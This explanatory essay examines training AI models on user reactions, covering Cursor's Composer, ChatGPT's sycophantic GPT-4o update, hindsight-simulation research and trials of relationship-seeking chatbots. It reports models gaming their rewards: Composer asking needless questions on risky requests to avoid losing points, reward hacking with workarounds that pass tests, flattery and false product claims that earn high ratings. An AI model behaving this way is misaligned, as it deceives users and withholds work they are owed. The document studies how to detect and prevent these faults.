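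A/B testers compare group sizes to catch faults like this, such as the one that dropped MSN's most engaged readers from its slide-show test. In training, the equivalent would be to track the share of examples the procedure discards and investigate if it rises.

The second fault involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could not lose points for code it did not write. In the invented example below, there are 100 requests. An edit has a 90% chance of lasting on 80 of them and a 40% chance on the other 20. A lasting edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1 point and a question scores 0.

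| Behaviour | Edits made | Edits that last | Share that last | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits every time | 100 | 80 | 80% | 60 |
| Asks a question on the 20 risky requests | 80 | 72 | 90% | 64 |

Asking questions raises both the reward and the share of edits that last, although programmers end up with eight fewer useful edits. The company would not notice this loss from the reward or the share, because only the number of edits falls. The share has the same weakness as a click-through rate, which can rise when a link appears less often.

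Cursor noticed the problem because it monitored how often Composer edited code, and that rate was dropping. Reading individual conversations would have been less useful, because a question about an ambiguous request looks sensible, and Cursor wants Composer to ask some questions like that. But nothing in the reward made further questions a bad choice. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen precipitously if they had left the reward alone, so they changed it until the rate stabilised.

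A falling edit rate could mean that the model is avoiding work or that its judgement has improved. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests that can help distinguish the two. One measures how the model handles ambiguous requests, and a model that avoids work should do badly on it. Another measures whether the model leaves the code alone when someone has only asked a question, which should catch a model that edits too eagerly.

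Staff also watch for new habits during Composer's simulated training and sometimes add a reward to correct them. They saw the model start putting long passages of reasoning in code comments and abandon its other tools for the terminal. This approach depends on somebody noticing each habit, and every added reward could have its own flaws.

### Do real users make hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on real sessions gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, but they argue that these exploits are less likely to succeed. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but whether the reward captures what users want is still in doubt.

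The four faults in this section offer a rough test of the claim.

| Fault | Did the users' reactions that the company scored reveal it? | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI's needless goodbyes | No, hearts rose by 28% | Researchers reading answers and counting words |
| ChatGPT's sycophancy | No, users preferred the model and returned more often | Expert testers before launch, and public complaints after it |
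| Composer's broken tool calls | No, the procedure discarded those examples | Not reported |
| Composer's evasive questions | No, a question could not lose points | Staff monitoring the edit rate |

The reward did not reveal the fault in any of these cases. ChatGPT's users objected quickly, which supports part of the claim, but they did so on social media, while the ratings and usage figures had looked good. Real users can therefore help a company discover a bad reward if the company also monitors reactions that the reward doesn't include.

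The claim is more plausible for programming than for conversation. A programmer has a task to finish, and code that fails to run will usually annoy them. Someone who wants reassurance may be delighted with a flattering answer and never find out it was wrong. Hearts increased most in emotional conversations, where users are least able to check an answer.

Simulations also have problems that real users would help to catch. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In some, an AI agent deleted a feature's code from a project and the model had to rebuild the feature, with a reward for passing the project's tests. The company reports that creating so many artificial tasks led to unexpected reward hacking. A programmer might reject a workaround that satisfies a test, but a simulation needs another check to detect it, such as a held-out test or human review.

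Small losses can accumulate over the short release cycle, and neither kind of feedback deals with this risk well. A release every five hours means up to 144 releases in 30 days. If each one made Composer 0.05% worse, no test before release would detect the change, but the total loss after a month would be about 7%. Cursor could detect this loss by keeping a small holdout group of programmers on a version from several weeks earlier.

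Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will increasingly work alone for hours before anyone looks at the result. Feedback will then be rarer but should be clearer, because the programmer will be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

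## Bringing delayed effects on users into training

After withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A holdout group could measure such changes, but it yields one comparison between groups of people, months later, whereas training requires a score for every answer.

### Slow outcomes and many answers

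A three-month outcome arrives too late to train the model that caused it. At one release every five hours, Cursor could have replaced Composer 432 times by then. A developer can still learn from old answers by weighting each one by the probability that the current model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model would. These weights quickly become extreme. If each token in a 500-token answer is now 1% more probable, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and a few such answers would dominate the update. Capping the weights prevents this but biases the result.

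The developer also has to work out which answers caused the outcome, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose someone receives 1,000 answers and then cancels their subscription. One answer may have been badly wrong, the tone may have annoyed them for weeks, or they may have finished the degree they wanted help with. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Comparing 16 answers to the same question helps, because useful tokens turn up more often in the better answers. The developer can't make a similar comparison over three months of use, because each user goes through those months only once.

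If half of all users stay for three months, and one kind of answer raises that share by 0.1 percentage points, a test needs about 3.9 million users in each group to detect the effect with 80% power. If a new model as a whole raises the share by 2 percentage points, 9,800 per group are enough. A holdout large enough to show that a model is better can therefore be far too small to show which answers made it better.

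### Three partial substitutes

A developer can keep a random group of users on an older model and use the result to choose between ways of training. For example, Meta could have compared its weights of 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts by their effect on retention after three months. This avoids credit assignment, because the developer judges the whole model. A long comparison also includes occasional users, whom short tests tend to miss, as Sigerson and colleagues point out. But the developer can make only a few decisions a year this way.

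Alternatively, the developer can train a reward model to predict a later outcome, such as whether the person will still be using the product in three months. This model can score an answer immediately, but it has to learn from past users, who differ in ways that affect both their conversations and whether they keep using the product. Comparing answers to the same prompt cancels whatever depends only on the prompt, but the reward model can still score a cheerful goodbye highly because cheerful goodbyes tend to follow conversations that were already going well. Data from randomly assigned model versions would help, though few developers have many versions with long-term results, and training would still push the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

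The third substitute is to ask people for a rating once they know how things turned out. Chatbots' advice often has consequences that people can report. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. A late rating also applies to a particular conversation, which makes credit assignment much easier. However, many people won't reply, and the results of career advice may take years to appear.

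### Showing the rater a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, remove the wait by simulating the consequences, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main experiment concerns a shopping assistant. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the shopper can't, and has to ask. Each training example has four steps:

1. A simulated shopper with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, questions the assistant.
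2. The shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a simulator predicts what happens next, for instance that the television turns out not to have 8K.
4. A judge sees two such conversations with their outcomes and picks the better service.

With ordinary feedback, the judge chooses without seeing the third step. A false claim that the television has 8K can then earn a good rating, because the shopper leaves happy.

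The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and measured true utility on a separate test set. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum score is 1. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to between −1 and 1. PPO trains against a reward model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the comparisons.

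| Training | Simulated outcome | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | From a 70B model | 0.35 | +0.18 |
| PPO | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | From a 70B model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| PPO | From the assistant's own 7B model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the shoppers bought something unsuitable, yet their average rating was close to the maximum. Training a Llama-3-8B model with immediate feedback on shopping alone also lowered its accuracy at spotting false answers to general questions, from 57% to 50%. After training with hindsight, its accuracy was 58%.

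One 70B model played the shopper, the simulator and the judge in the main experiments, so the test with real people matters more. In that test, 200 participants used assistants built on Llama-3-8B. They rated the service right after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
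| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used the first rating would have found no clear difference between the two assistants, because the difference of 0.05 is about a third of its standard error. The later gaps are large, but the assistants' replies were written in advance for only ten shopping scenarios, so the 200 participants provide less evidence than 200 independent observations would.

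### What the simulator gets wrong

A developer can leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that an assistant's false claims can't improve the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant then has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions. Their argument holds for lying, but the assistant still influences which outcome the simulator has to predict. Suppose the simulator predicts that 90% of people who buy brand A will be happy, when only 50% really are, and correctly predicts 70% for brand B. Training will favour an assistant that recommends A, because the judge will see more happy customers in the simulation, even though B would satisfy more real ones.

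Training with the smaller simulator in the first table still gave positive utility, even though that simulator was less accurate. This is encouraging, but shopping is an easy case because a list of features shows whether a television has 8K. No such list shows whether someone should leave a job, or whether a year of confiding in a chatbot will make them lonelier.

Slow effects also need a long simulation. The theory discounts each later step by a factor γ, so the share of total value that falls after step *N* is

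$$\gamma^{N+1}$$

If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a simulation that stops after 90 days leaves out 40% of the value. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture long, complicated chains of events. A developer could check the simulator against real outcomes for a sample of users, as a firm checks a surrogate against its few long experiments.

### Trials that last for weeks

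Some effects on users can only be measured by following people over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

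None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whatever their condition. But the amount of use wasn't randomised, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial also compared only different ways of using ChatGPT, so it can't show whether using it is good or bad for people.

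The lack of significant effects doesn't rule out modest ones. With about 327 people per interaction type, a simple comparison of two types has 80% power only for differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. The conversations did differ between conditions, though, and an evaluator who read only the transcripts might have assumed that those differences mattered to people's lives.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger trial in which 2,028 British adults were assigned to talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation. The researchers made five versions of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity at different strengths. At one extreme, the model was warm, joked and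 claimed feelings and experiences, and at the other it was cold and formal. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones over the month.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points out of 100 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | 3.2 to 8.5 |
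| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The relationship-seeking models' lead on engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. A reward based on first impressions would overstate their lasting lead more than twofold, although people still found them more engaging after four weeks. People also became sadder about ending the conversations over time, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking models.

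Engagement and attachment both peaked at half the maximum dose. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at a little over a quarter of the maximum. Training on immediate ratings might push a model up towards the dose at which people become most attached. Developers could instead use results like these to help set a ceiling on relationship-seeking. Loneliness can't be measured quickly enough to use during training, but a grader can score each answer for relationship-seeking. Developers would need to check the ceiling in new trials, because a model could learn to create attachment in ways that the grader misses.

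Longer studies exist, but most are observational. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so predicted more loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less interaction with other people. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial with American college students, but the app it tested was designed to improve wellbeing, so the results would be weak evidence about a general chatbot trained on user ratings.

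### Retention is not welfare

Even if a developer solved all these problems and could train a model directly on three-month retention, the model might learn to make people dependent on it. Economists have long known that people keep buying things that do them no good, and a retention metric counts a dependent user the same as a well-served one.

Kirk and colleagues found signs of this pattern, classifying 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 assigned to a relationship-seeking model. This evidence is limited because the classification rests on noisy individual trends and uses sadness when conversations ended as the measure of "wanting". Participants also talked to the model on a set schedule, so the study could not show how often they would have come back by choice. *A Longitudinal Randomized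 Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller trial, points the other way. It assigned people to three weeks of either the companion chatbot Replika or word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and at a follow-up four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

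OpenAI publicly treats retention as a sign of usefulness. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and says that returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". It introduced break reminders and promised that ChatGPT would help people think through decisions such as whether to leave a partner, without deciding for them.

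Some of OpenAI's conduct supports this. It withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though users had returned to it more often, and later released a safer model that some users disliked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, report that these users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend. But OpenAI had launched the update partly because of those return visits, and it later set a growth target for daily users. In October 2025 it moved to let people choose a friendlier personality. Return visits show that people want to come back, but the company's argument holds only if they do so mainly because ChatGPT is useful.

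### Measuring welfare more directly

Developers can survey people about whether a product has helped them, but the timing matters. Ratings given during a conversation reward some of the behaviour that developers should worry about. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The shopping study suggests that surveys work better after people have found out the truth. Even later surveys won't detect the problem if someone never discovers that the praise for their novel was empty, and they miss people who have stopped using the product.

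Asking users what they want gives them more say. A developer could ask new users how much time they want to spend with a chatbot, or whether they want a friend or a tool, and then measure how well the product matches their answers. It should ask before they have used the product much, since a month with a relationship-seeking model increased people's wish for AI companionship. Asking how much money people would need to give up a product, as researchers did with Facebook, has the same problem, because a dependent person may demand a lot.

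Task outcomes are harder to distort. A developer can check whether code still works a week later or whether someone had to ask the same question again. Measuring these outcomes comes closest to OpenAI's stated aim. Charm also seems to have little effect on how useful people judge a model to be, since participants did not rate the relationship-seeking models as more helpful. But when someone only wants company, there is no task outcome to measure.

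For those conversations, a developer could use standard questionnaires on loneliness, depression and wellbeing as guardrails in a long A/B test. Ruling out an average loss of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 6,300 completed surveys in each group, which a service with hundreds of millions of users could collect. The results arrive too late to reward individual answers, so they stay more independent of training than a grader's scores. The test should also compare how many people in each group got much worse. If 1% of users became worse off by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the model would probably pass on the average alone.
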